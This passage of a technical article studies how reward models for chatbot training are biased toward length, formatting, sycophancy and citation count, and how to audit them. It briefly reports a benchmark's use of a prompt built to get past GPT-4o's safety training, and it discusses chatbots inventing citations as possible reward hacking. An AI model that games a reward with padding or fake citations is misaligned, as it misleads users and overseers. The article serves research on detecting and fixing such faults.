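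Whether a person or a language model wrote the text can have the same effect. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that current reward models were much less accurate when a person wrote the better story and a language model wrote the worse one. They apparently favoured machine writing, the opposite of the upvote-only model's bias on forum questions. If all the good answers in a test come from a chatbot and all the bad ones from people, a model that favours machine writing could rank the two groups correctly without recognising quality.

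Averages can also hide biases that point in opposite directions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that leading reward models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but favoured those about gender and occupation. The combined total was near zero, which looked like neutrality. A histogram for each category would show the difference.

Comparing only answers of similar length, or only answers by the same chatbot, rules out one explanation at a time. The remaining features still vary together, so finding the cause requires changing one feature of an answer and keeping the rest fixed.

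## Which held-out tests expose the fault?

In a held-out test, the developer keeps some labelled pairs of answers out of training and counts how often the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. If the labels come from votes, the test can't reveal a bias that the voters share, because the same bias affects which answers count as preferred.

Suppose the better-formatted answer is correct in half of all pairs, and voters choose the correct answer in 90% of those pairs but only 45% of the rest. A reward model that always chooses the correct answer then agrees with 67.5% of the votes, while one that always chooses the better-formatted answer agrees with 72.5%. The second model looks better, although it picks the correct answer only half the time.

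Recent results may show a similar effect. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges of answer pairs. Some pairs had labels from arena votes, and others came from RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark whose labels do not depend on user votes. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on RewardBench 2 (92.0% against 90.1%) but agreed with arena voters much less often (62.7% against 69.8%). The newer model may detect errors that voters miss, though a difference in taste could produce the same figures.

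Held-out votes show whether a reward model has learned to predict voters. Testing whether it recognises good answers requires pairs in which something other than votes determines the better answer.

### Building the pairs

The simplest test of relevance pairs a question's real answer with an answer to a related question. To find related questions, Rosset and colleagues converted every Stack Exchange question into an embedding and took each question's ten nearest neighbours. They excluded neighbours whose similarity exceeded a hand-set threshold, because an answer to a near-paraphrase may also answer the original question.

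A test of accuracy needs a wrong answer that looks as good as the right one. Rosset and colleagues made believable false answers from open-book answers because those contain more facts to alter. They had ChatGPT change one claim at a time, since chatbots tend to resist direct requests for false information.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write correct answers and then insert errors into them, with a long prompt designed to overcome the model's safety training. Human annotators checked both versions. Fewer than 200 of the 519 general questions were kept (the paper gives both 183 and 129). One concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition, and replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong. A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version with the same error 4.66.

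Planted errors may differ from the mistakes chatbots make on their own. Questions with checkable answers let a test use those natural mistakes instead. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had a chatbot answer each question 32 times and checked every answer automatically, for instance by running the code. They dropped questions the chatbot nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, then paired right answers with wrong ones. Both answers in a pair come from the same chatbot, so a reward model can't pass by recognising the stronger chatbot. The method works only for subjects with definite answers, and a chatbot can reach a right answer through bad reasoning or luck.

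Grounding is harder to test. In a grounded answer, the main claims rest on relevant sources that support them, so the test has to vary the sources. The cleanest design has one chatbot answer the same question twice under identical instructions, first with relevant passages and then with irrelevant ones. In the 2023 test the instructions also differed, so style might explain the upvote-only model's poor result.

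Passages that are on the right subject but lack the answer test abstention better than random passages do, because they make the test harder. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) took 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, they removed the passage that answered it, along with the rest of that passage's topic section, and supplied ten other passages instead. Four chatbots correctly declined to answer 95.0% of the time when the passages were random, but only 74.0% when a keyword search had selected them.

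To see whether a reward model uses the passages at all, the tester can score each pair with and without them:

$$\Delta = \big[f(x,e,y^+) - f(x,e,y^-)\big] - \big[f(x,y^+) - f(x,y^-)\big].$$

Here $e$ stands for the relevant passages, $y^+$ for the better answer and $y^-$ for the worse one. A positive $\Delta$ means that the passages widened the better answer's lead. The subtraction removes any effect of longer input that is the same for both answers. Rosset and colleagues reported the average change for only one answer in each pair, which makes their result harder to interpret. Repeating the test with irrelevant passages of the same length is a useful control. If $\Delta$ is just as large, the model is not using the passages' content.

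When a question has no checkable answer, the tester needs expert judges. They should see the answers in random order, along with the cited sources, and should not know which system wrote each answer or how the reward model scored it. Even careful judges disagree. On the 500 research questions, the annotators' agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The tester should therefore also report how often one expert agrees with the majority of the others, as a guide to how well a reward model could do.

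### What the public benchmarks test

Developers can get part of this from public benchmarks. RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and Preference Proxy Evaluations (Frick and colleagues) are general tests with no source passages. *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for answers written from retrieved documents. Franzone and colleagues used another such benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, and turned their legal questions into a third, LegalRewardBench.

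| Benchmark | Size | What is wrong with the losing answer | Tests grounding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 questions | Factual or mathematical errors, ignored instructions, poor handling of harmful requests, or irrelevance | No |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 questions | Errors in facts, mathematics or code, or poor handling of harmful requests | No |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, votes | 16,038 pairs | It lost an arena vote | No |
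| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness | 2,555 questions | It failed an automatic check | No |
| RAG-RewardBench | 1,485 pairs | Poor citations or reasoning, a failure to abstain, or reliance on a false document, among others | Yes |
| ContextualJudgeBench | 2,000 pairs | Unsupported claims, omissions, padding, or a wrong decision about whether to answer | Yes |
| LegalRewardBench | 1,220 pairs | Mostly a wrong decision about whether to answer | Partly |

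In most of RewardBench 2, the reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. The Focus subset is the closest to a related-question test. A language model slightly changed each question, and chatbots answered the changed version to produce the wrong answers. The highest average in the paper was 84.1%, for an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. It scored 98.4% on Focus, 84.6% on factual accuracy and 66.3% on precise instructions, such as a ban on one letter of the alphabet. The best current reward models can evidently spot off-topic answers of this kind but still have trouble with factual errors.

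Later papers often change the format, so their scores are not directly comparable. Lai and colleagues used pairs, where guessing scores 50%. Their best judge, GPT-5 without extended reasoning, scored 93.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.1% on these pairs but 79.5% in the original format. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) keeps the four-answer format but omits the subset of questions with several right answers.

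RM-Bench has three versions of each answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. *AdaJudge* (2026) explains that a comparison is easy if the right answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the right answer is plainer. The match is imperfect because the detailed wrong answers to general questions average 406 tokens and the right ones 351, so a reward model that favours short answers has a small advantage even in the normal comparisons.

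Reward models trained on votes did poorly on RM-Bench. Liu and colleagues tested models built from the same 13-billion-parameter language model, each trained on 60,000 pairs. Average accuracy was 56.9% with training on Stack Exchange votes, 52.2% with arena votes, and 60.1% with Anthropic's human comparisons. The best model in the 2024 paper averaged 70.1% but scored only 46.6% on the hard comparisons.

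On the correctness half of Preference Proxy Evaluations, the best reward model in the original paper chose the right answer 69% of the time. A baseline that chose the longer answer scored 46% overall and 31% on code, so length was a poor guide to correctness. On graduate-level science questions, the reward models scored only 53–59%.

A reward model that resists attractive style can still be poor at judging whether answers are grounded in their sources. OffsetBias (Park et al., 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on data designed to counter evaluators' biases. The model scored 64% on the correctness questions, second among the reward models tested, and 50.2% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, slightly above the overall leader. But on RAG-RewardBench, it scored 57.3% on citations and 50.0% when the retrieved documents conflicted.

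The best of the 45 reward models tested on RAG-RewardBench, a 70-billion-parameter model, scored 78.3% overall and 68.1% on citations. Four commercial language models supplied the benchmark's labels, and Jin and colleagues discarded answers that these models rated inconsistently. The models' ratings correlated well with human ratings (0.84 on average and 0.78 for citations), but the labels still contain any bias the four models share.

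Franzone and colleagues tested 18 models on 373 ContextualJudgeBench pairs and found overall accuracies of 46.3% to 62.0%. The models failed most clearly when the passages did not contain the answer and the better response was to abstain. No model chose the abstention in more than half of these pairs, and one 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model chose it in only 2%. Most of the 18 were ordinary language models, for which the researchers ranked responses by the probability the model assigned them. That method favours short text, so those results are weaker evidence about reward models trained to give scores.

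Even the Skywork result needs caution. Two 8-billion-parameter models from the same series scored 71.9% and 70.5% on the abstention pairs in RAG-RewardBench. Differences in the losing answers or the input format could explain such a gap, and neither figure is a reliable estimate of how the model treats abstention in general.

Only 12 of LegalRewardBench's 156 test pairs depend on whether the passages support a response's claims, while 138 depend on the decision to answer or abstain. The labels for support are also the least certain. Four AI judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a response had attempted an answer (kappa 0.998) but much less on whether the passages supported it (0.38). A developer who cares about citations will probably have to build more pairs that test support and have people check them.

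### Reading a score

On a test with two answers per question, a score near 50% means that the reward model shows no overall signal for the property under test. A score well below 50% means a reversed preference, so the worse answer usually gets the higher score. The margin of error shows how far below 50% is far enough. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent pairs, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

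At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 9.8 percentage points for 100 pairs, 4.9 for 400 and 2.5 for 1,600. With 400 pairs, 53% is compatible with guessing, while 40% is clear evidence of a reversed preference. The formula works badly near 0% or 100%, where the Wilson interval is more reliable. The Skywork model's 2% is consistent with one correct choice in 50 pairs, for which the Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 10.5%. That whole range is far below 50%, so even a sample this small would be clear evidence of a reversed preference.

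A score near 50% can also hide a very high score on one group of questions and a very low score on another. Franzone and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model yes-or-no questions about US housing law, and it chose the right answer 54.2% of the time. It almost always chose "yes", so it scored 100% on questions where "yes" was right and 0.3% on the others. The average of the two groups' scores is 50.2%.

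Length can mislead in the same way. In the 347 LegalRewardBench pairs where the right response is to abstain, the right response averages 12 tokens and the wrong one 104. In the 610 pairs where the right response is an answer and the wrong one is an abstention, the averages are 94 and 11. A model that always chose the longer response would score about 64% on these pairs without reading the passages.

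A test should report accuracy separately for pairs in which the better answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter, and give the two figures equal weight. The average alone can hide a bias, as RM-Bench shows. One 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 64.9%, scoring 90.7% on the easy comparisons and 34.5% on the hard ones. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct averaged 64.8%, but scored 57.5% on the easy comparisons and 69.4% on the hard ones. The first model favours elaborate answers and the second favours plain ones.

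### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, and the factual accuracy subset was the most predictive. Jin and colleagues also report a strong positive correlation between RAG-RewardBench scores and best-of-N results on retrieval tasks. We would expect this, because the benchmarks and best-of-N both involve choosing among finished answers.

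The evidence is more mixed when the chatbot itself changes during training. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to pick preferred and rejected answers for direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on such pairs. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct per reward model and entered the resulting chatbots in the arena, where users cast 12,190 votes. A reward model's accuracy on held-out arena votes correlated at 0.77 with its chatbot's arena rating. Its score on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with that rating.

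That result supports testing on votes if the aim is to win votes. It is weaker evidence about quality, because a shared taste for formatting would raise both the benchmark score and the arena rating. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style, the correlations fell slightly for the vote-based measures and stayed the same for the correctness measures. The sample is also small. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, even before allowing for the many measures they compared.

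Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between RM-Bench scores and the performance of chatbots after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. They used only four reward models, two of which were trained on Stack Exchange and arena votes.

Other experiments found little connection between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the chatbot trained with it. Malik and colleagues trained a chatbot with each of 17 reward models. Decent and good ones, with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5, gave similar results. Some of the highest scorers barely improved the chatbot, because they came from a different base model or had trained on different kinds of question. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. *Nemotron-Cascade* also found that a higher score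 on the original RewardBench did not always lead to a better chatbot. In its experiments, a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length stable.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They attribute this to accuracy counting every mistake equally, whereas a mistake affects training only if the language model is likely to write the overrated answer and that answer scores above the language model's average.

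Suppose the chatbot's answers to a question average 1.0, and the reward model gives a right answer 0.2 and a wrong one 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but training will tend to make both answers less likely. Shang and colleagues therefore count a pair as correct whenever

$$r(x,y^-) < \max\big(r(x,y^+),\, \bar r(x)\big),$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the chatbot's own answers. This measure usually predicted improvement better, though still weakly. The researchers used another reward model to measure true quality, so their results also depend on that model's faults. By their reasoning, a bonus for unsupported citations would be especially harmful in a chatbot that already writes many of them.

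Lai and colleagues compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. RRM-32B scored 88.5% on RewardBench 2 and Qwen3-14B scored 87.9%, and they agreed with arena votes equally often. When the researchers used each to train the same chatbot, its reward scores rose in both cases. The chatbot improved when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its performance on other tests collapsed when trained with RRM-32B.

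RRM-32B made the right choice for the wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points, more often than Qwen3-14B did. On RewardBench 2, this happened in 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. A comparison of two models is not enough to establish that poor reasons caused the collapse. The percentages also depend on one model's judgment, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether other models' reasons matched them.

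*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning results than other benchmarks' scores do. It tests whether answers suit individual users, so this result may not hold for accuracy or grounding.

On this evidence, a low score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a high score is not enough to approve it for reinforcement learning. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the arena rating of the chatbot trained with it better than its average result did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a chatbot can exploit any area where the reward model is weak during training. A developer should therefore set a pass mark for each test, not for the average.

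### A small audit

The following audit uses 2,200 pairs. The pass marks are examples, and a developer should adjust them to the intended use before scoring anything.

| Better answer | Worse answer | Pairs | Correct choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer to the question | Related-question answer | 400 | 336 (84%) |
| Accurate answer | Same answer with altered facts | 400 | 298 (74.5%) |
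| Written from relevant passages | Written from irrelevant passages | 400 | 298 (74.5%) |
| Answer if the passages suffice, otherwise abstention | The opposite choice | 400 | 298 (74.5%) |
| Passes an automatic check | Fails the check, same chatbot | 400 | 260 (65%) |
| Majority choice of three blind experts | The other answer | 200 | 114 (57%) |

Each mark is the smallest number of correct choices for which the whole 95% Wilson interval lies above a chosen level. The level is 80% for related questions, 70% for the next three tests, 60% for checkable answers and 50% for expert judgement. Related questions have the highest level because strong reward models already reject most off-topic answers. Expert judgement has the lowest because the experts will disagree.

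In each test with 400 pairs, the better answer should be longer in 200 pairs and shorter in the other 200, and the reward model should choose correctly in at least 114 pairs of each group. This prevents a model from passing just because it prefers longer answers. In the abstention test, the split will be almost even if the passages contain enough information to answer half the questions, because abstentions are usually short. In the test judged by experts, the experts decide which answer is better only after the pairs have been made, so the developer can only report the split afterwards.

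A total of 180 or fewer correct choices out of 400 indicates a reversed preference, and a total from 181 to 219 is consistent with guessing. A total of 220 or more that falls below the pass mark shows some signal, but not enough to pass.

If the reward model accepts source passages, the developer should score the relevant-evidence pairs with and without the passages and count the pairs whose result changes. Suppose adding the passages changes 30 pairs from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. If the passages made no difference on average, an imbalance at least this large would occur only about 4% of the time, so the model should fail the test.

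Each question should supply only one pair per test, to keep the pairs independent, and must not appear in the reward model's training data. People should also check a random sample of the constructed pairs, since a perfect reward model would score only 90% on a test with 10% of its labels reversed. Expert judgement will take the most time. Experts spent 15 to 30 minutes per question in the 2023 comparison of Reddit answers. At that rate, having three experts judge each of 200 pairs would take 150 to 300 hours in total.

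A developer who uses the audit to choose among many reward models should test the chosen model again on new questions, because the highest audit score is partly luck. The developer should then run a best-of-N trial before any reinforcement learning. A chatbot writes 16 answers to each of 200 new questions, and the reward model scores them. Experts then compare the highest-scoring answer with a random one from the other 15, without knowing which is which. If they prefer the highest-scoring answer for fewer than 114 questions, the trial has not shown that choosing by score improves the chatbot's answers.

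## How can editing one feature at a time show what a model rewards?

To find out why a reward model scores some answers below others, a tester can take one answer, change a single surface feature, leave the content alone and score both versions. The result is the change in score,

$$\Delta_k = r(x, y_k) - r(x, y),$$

where $y$ is the original answer to question $x$ and $y_k$ is the same answer with feature $k$ changed. Both versions answer the same question, so the arbitrary offset between questions cancels. Unlike a regression on votes, the test also creates the difference instead of finding it in existing data, so a padded answer is longer without being more complete.

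### One answer in four versions

Suppose a user asks whether boiling removes lead from tap water. Source 1 is a health agency's page stating that it does not. Source 2 is about the boiling point of water at high altitude. The scores in the table are invented for illustration, and the last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to them.

| Version | Text | Score | Change | Chance of beating the plain version |
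|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Boiling does not remove lead from water [1]. | 2.0 | – | – |
| Hedged | I may be wrong, but boiling does not remove lead from water [1]. | 1.2 | −0.8 | 31% |
| Irrelevant citation | Boiling does not remove lead from water [1][2]. | 2.3 | +0.3 | 57% |
| Lengthened | Boiling does not remove lead from water [1]. In other words, if there is lead in the water before you boil it, there will still be lead in it afterwards. | 2.4 | +0.4 | 60% |

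None of the edits makes the answer more useful, but two of them raise its score. For the citation, the tester should also add a second *relevant* source. If that raises the score by 0.3 as well, the reward model is responding to the number of citations rather than their content. The input must include the sources, or at least their titles, because otherwise even a perfect reward model could not detect that source 2 is irrelevant.

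The lower score for the hedged version is partly justified, since the source leaves no doubt. It becomes a fault if a wrong answer scores higher than the hedged one. For example, if "Boiling removes lead from water [1]" scores 1.5, the reward model ranks the two plain answers correctly but puts the confident error above the hedged correct answer. The hedge also adds five words, so the tester should try a neutral phrase of the same length, such as "In answer to your question". If that phrase lowers the score by 0.1, the expression of doubt accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.8-point drop.

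A single answer is weak evidence, so the tester repeats each edit on many answers and reports the average score change and how often the score rose. If the changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, testing 400 answers gives the average a margin of error of about 0.1 points.

### Edits that change too much

Editing hundreds of long answers by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a language model do it, but the model tends to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed this with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to change its first letter from a vowel to a consonant, or from a consonant to a vowel. A review's first letter should not affect its score, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos, which could affect it.

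One review began with a vowel, contained typos and scored −7.6. A version rewritten so that it no longer began with a vowel scored −5.6. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite that version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites were free of typos, so comparing them correctly shows that beginning with a vowel has no effect. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

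In general, let $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ be a rewrite of answer $y$ that has the feature and $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ a rewrite that lacks it. For an answer that has the feature to begin with, the corrected estimate is

$$r\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

For an answer without the feature, the rewrites happen in the reverse order. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the error in the estimate from a single rewrite grew, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

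The correction assumes that the accidental changes are the same, on average, in both directions, and that they affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. The first assumption may well fail for length, because a language model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and delete some when it shortens one. The longer version can then have more content even after two rewrites, so the tester should check that both versions make the same claims.

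With this method, length had a much smaller effect on the scores of several leading reward models than it appeared to have in a comparison of average scores for long and short answers. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That may be true of the models they tested, but later experiments with controlled edits still found substantial effects of length.

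### How people react to the same edits

A change in score shows bias only if the edit did not improve the answer by that much. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had three people judge each edited pair as well, and used the majority's choice. They studied five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, they used 100 questions and made the pairs with the two-rewrite method.

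Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference pairs, scored the answers. The researchers report how often the models gave the higher score to the version with more of the feature, and how often that choice conflicted with the human majority. Across all five features, 39.4% of choices conflicted.

Structure had the largest effect on the scores but was the smallest problem when compared with people's preferences. The reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often, and the models' scores conflicted with people's choices on only about 15% of pairs. The models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time.

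In the pairs testing jargon, the reward models chose the technical version 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The models were close to indifferent to a feature that people disliked. They disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, while choices unrelated to people's would be expected to disagree on about 49%. The models' scores therefore gave essentially no indication of when people welcomed jargon.

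The reward models also disagreed with people on more than half of the vagueness pairs, choosing the vague version about 61% of the time. The edit may have changed structure as well as vagueness, so some of this preference could be for structure. In the paper's example, the vague answer is a series of short labelled points and the specific one is ordinary prose.

Human majorities are also an imperfect standard, because the test misses any fault that people share, such as a preference for lists that add nothing. The three judges of vagueness were the researchers, who knew the subject but also knew what the study was about.

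### Length, doubt and agreement in strong reward models

When a question has a known answer, no human majority is needed to judge the responses. Fein and colleagues used such questions to test five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 rankings. To test the effect of length, they used school mathematics problems and compared a wrong solution with a concise correct one and a padded version of the correct one. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the padded ones 477. To test the effect of expressing doubt, they added a phrase of uncertainty to the correct answer on four sets of questions.

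The researchers tested sycophancy by editing the question instead. They had the user suggest a wrong answer, then counted how often the reward model scored that answer highest. They used only questions that the reward model had got right without the suggestion.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Padded correct answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with the user's wrong answer |
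|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |

The older model could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it chose the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was padded. A tester who had used only padded solutions would have mistaken a bias toward length for skill at mathematics. The four newer models penalized padding, which is reasonable in itself, but the penalty was large enough that they chose wrong solutions more often.

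Hedging lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. The effect also depended on the questions. AllenAI-Llama-8B correctly gave a higher score to the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time on one set of factual questions, but only 5.6% of the time on mathematics.

When the user suggested the right answer, AllenAI-Llama-8B chose it 99.6% of the time, so it seems to follow the user whether the user is right or wrong. The older model chose the right answer only 60.2% of the time, although it had previously chosen it on every one of these questions, so its 63.3% agreement with wrong suggestions may reflect general instability more than deference.

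Fein and colleagues also found that moving the correct option within a list changed every model's accuracy. Most of their tests use short answers to questions with one right answer, so the percentages may not apply to long answers with sources.

### Changing only the references

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) made the edits most relevant to the problem of grounded answers. They took 169 pairs of answers to research questions and changed the reference list of one answer in each pair, leaving its text and citation numbers the same. Four language models, none of which could open the sources, then chose the better answer. One of them, Skywork-Critic-70B, was a reward model that states a choice instead of giving a score.

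All four chose the edited answer less often, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points, when the researchers replaced the publication years with wrong ones or shuffled the words in the titles. When the researchers instead swapped the web addresses among the references, so that every link led to the wrong page, the drops were only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and two of the four were not statistically significant.

Wrong years in the past lowered scores by 2.7 to 9.2 points more than years in the future did, although a future year is obviously wrong. This suggests that the scores depended partly on how recent the references looked rather than on whether they were valid. However, in the researchers' regressions on a much larger dataset, none of the four models showed a significant preference for newer references. Hou and colleagues do not establish how much the models' judgements depend on whether the citations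 are valid.

### Proposing the features automatically

Controlled edits can only test features that someone has thought of. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to suggest them. This model reads two answers that a reward model has scored and proposes reasons for the difference, such as "answers the question directly before providing context". Another language model then tests each reason by editing the answers. If the reason is right, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should reduce its score. The researchers trained the first model further on pairs of reasons, one that had passed both tests and one that had not.

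They evaluated it on 300 new pairs of answers, with three reasons for each pair. The table gives the results for one of the three reward models they studied, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1.

| Source of the reasons | Adding raised the score | Removing lowered the score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Explainer before further training | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
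| Explainer after further training | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

More than half of even the best explainer's reasons were wrong or at least unconfirmed, and GPT-4o's reasons failed more often. A plausible explanation of a score is therefore weak evidence until someone tests it. The two tests are also lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If edits moved the score up or down at random, a meaningless reason would pass both tests about a quarter of the time.

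Editing in both directions can also reveal a faulty edit. One question in the paper is "Why can cattle fly?" The lower-scoring answer included a muddled sentence about cattle having wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, but this made the answer clearer about the false premise as well as more direct. In the higher-scoring answer, the editor moved the same statement from the beginning to the end, and the score fell from 7.06 to 5.75. The second edit barely changed the content, so 1.3 points is probably a better estimate than 2.7 of how much the model rewards directness.

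Language models rated the quality of the edits above 9 out of 10 on average, so a high rating evidently does not guarantee that an edit changed only one feature.

From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six candidate biases:

- padding
- polished wording
- repetition of the user's own details
- mention of neighbouring topics
- more assertive phrasing
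- numerical statements of uncertainty

Each example edit changes the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The assertive version only replaces "can" with "should", which is close to an ideal edit. The last version adds a claim of 80–90% confidence that nothing in the question supports. Giving that version a higher score would be a more serious fault than favoring a style, because it would reward an invented fact.

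### Did the votes cause the bias?

An edit shows that a reward model responds to a feature, but not where the response came from. The training labels are one place to look. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes hand edits on an older 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on Anthropic's human comparisons. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, and made-up web addresses scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. A commenter then counted web addresses in the training pairs. Only the rejected answer contained one in 940 pairs, and only the preferred answer did in 199. The answer with an address lost in 83% of these pairs, so the labels are a plausible source of the model's bias against web addresses.

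Bharadwaj and colleagues made a similar check on 2,500 of the pairs used to train their four reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these shares correspond to leads of 0.64 and 0.18 reward points, so the models could easily have learned a preference for structure and a slight one for jargon from the labels.

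Length and vagueness are harder to explain this way. Each correlated with the training labels about as much as with people's choices on the edited pairs, and people usually chose the shorter version. So the model's preference for longer answers must have come at least partly from something other than a simple majority of labels favoring them.

One possible source of a reward model's bias is the language model it was trained from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares two reward models trained with identical settings on the same set of about 77,000 pairs, one starting from Llama 3.2 3B and the other from Gemma 2 2B. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama version ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while the Gemma version favored words about relationships, such as "love". The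 two language models already differed in this way before any preference training.

The gap narrowed early in training, then stayed roughly constant for the last two thirds. In further runs, the amount of preference data affected the gap, but its source made little difference. Removing most of the gap between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 pairs, and that many did not close the gap between either of them and a third starting model, Qwen. These results concern values expressed in single words, so they don't show that a preference for length or citations also comes from the starting model. They do show that a bias in a vote-trained reward model may not come from the votes.

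A fair comparison starts with the same language model and changes only the labels. A developer could train one copy on voters' labels for a set of answer pairs and another on experts' labels for the same pairs, then have both score the same answers before and after each edit. A third copy, trained on random labels, would show what the starting model and the training process contribute without any real preferences. The developer should train each version several times with different random seeds and compare how often an edit raises the score, not by how much.

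Repeating the experiment with a second starting model would show how much each factor matters. The illustrative figures below show the share of answers whose score rises when the tester adds an irrelevant citation.

| | Voters' labels | Experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model A | 70% | 52% |
| Starting model B | 62% | 44% |

Here the voters' labels add 18 points with either starting model, while the choice of starting model changes the result by 8 points. If the two columns had matched, the votes would not be the cause of the bias, however strongly the reward models favoured irrelevant citations.

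Existing comparisons fall short of this design. For example, the vote-trained reward models that Liu and colleagues tested on RM-Bench shared a starting model with one trained on Anthropic's comparisons, but their training data had different questions and answers as well as different labels. A cheaper alternative is to keep one set of votes and reverse some of the labels in pairs where the answers differ in their number of citations. If the votes cause the model to reward citations, the effect of adding a citation should rise and fall with the share of labels that favour more citations.

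The same difficulty arises in testing whether the reward changed the chatbot. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found that language models invented citations at a rate of 56.7% after the training that turns them into chatbots, compared with 4.8% before. A simple preference model given only surface features of the citations chose the chatbots' answers 86% of the time, because they cited more. A scorer that counts citations would therefore reward invented ones, but the increase could also come from the models simply following instructions. Naboulsi concludes that proving the cause requires an experiment that changes the reward during training.

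Even if voters' and experts' labels clearly differed, it would still be unclear whether forum answers with many links win because readers like links or because their authors post early and get a better place on the page. Arena answers have no such advantage, so if a reward model trained on arena labels responds to added citations in the same way as one trained on forum votes, exposure is unlikely to be the main cause.

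## Which repairs work, and what do they show about the cause?

Some repairs help show what caused a fault. If a developer adds one kind of comparison to the training data and the fault disappears, the lack of such comparisons was probably part of the cause. Subtracting points for every extra word is less informative, because it would reduce a preference for long answers whether that preference came from the votes, the starting model or the training method.

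### Adding comparisons one kind at a time

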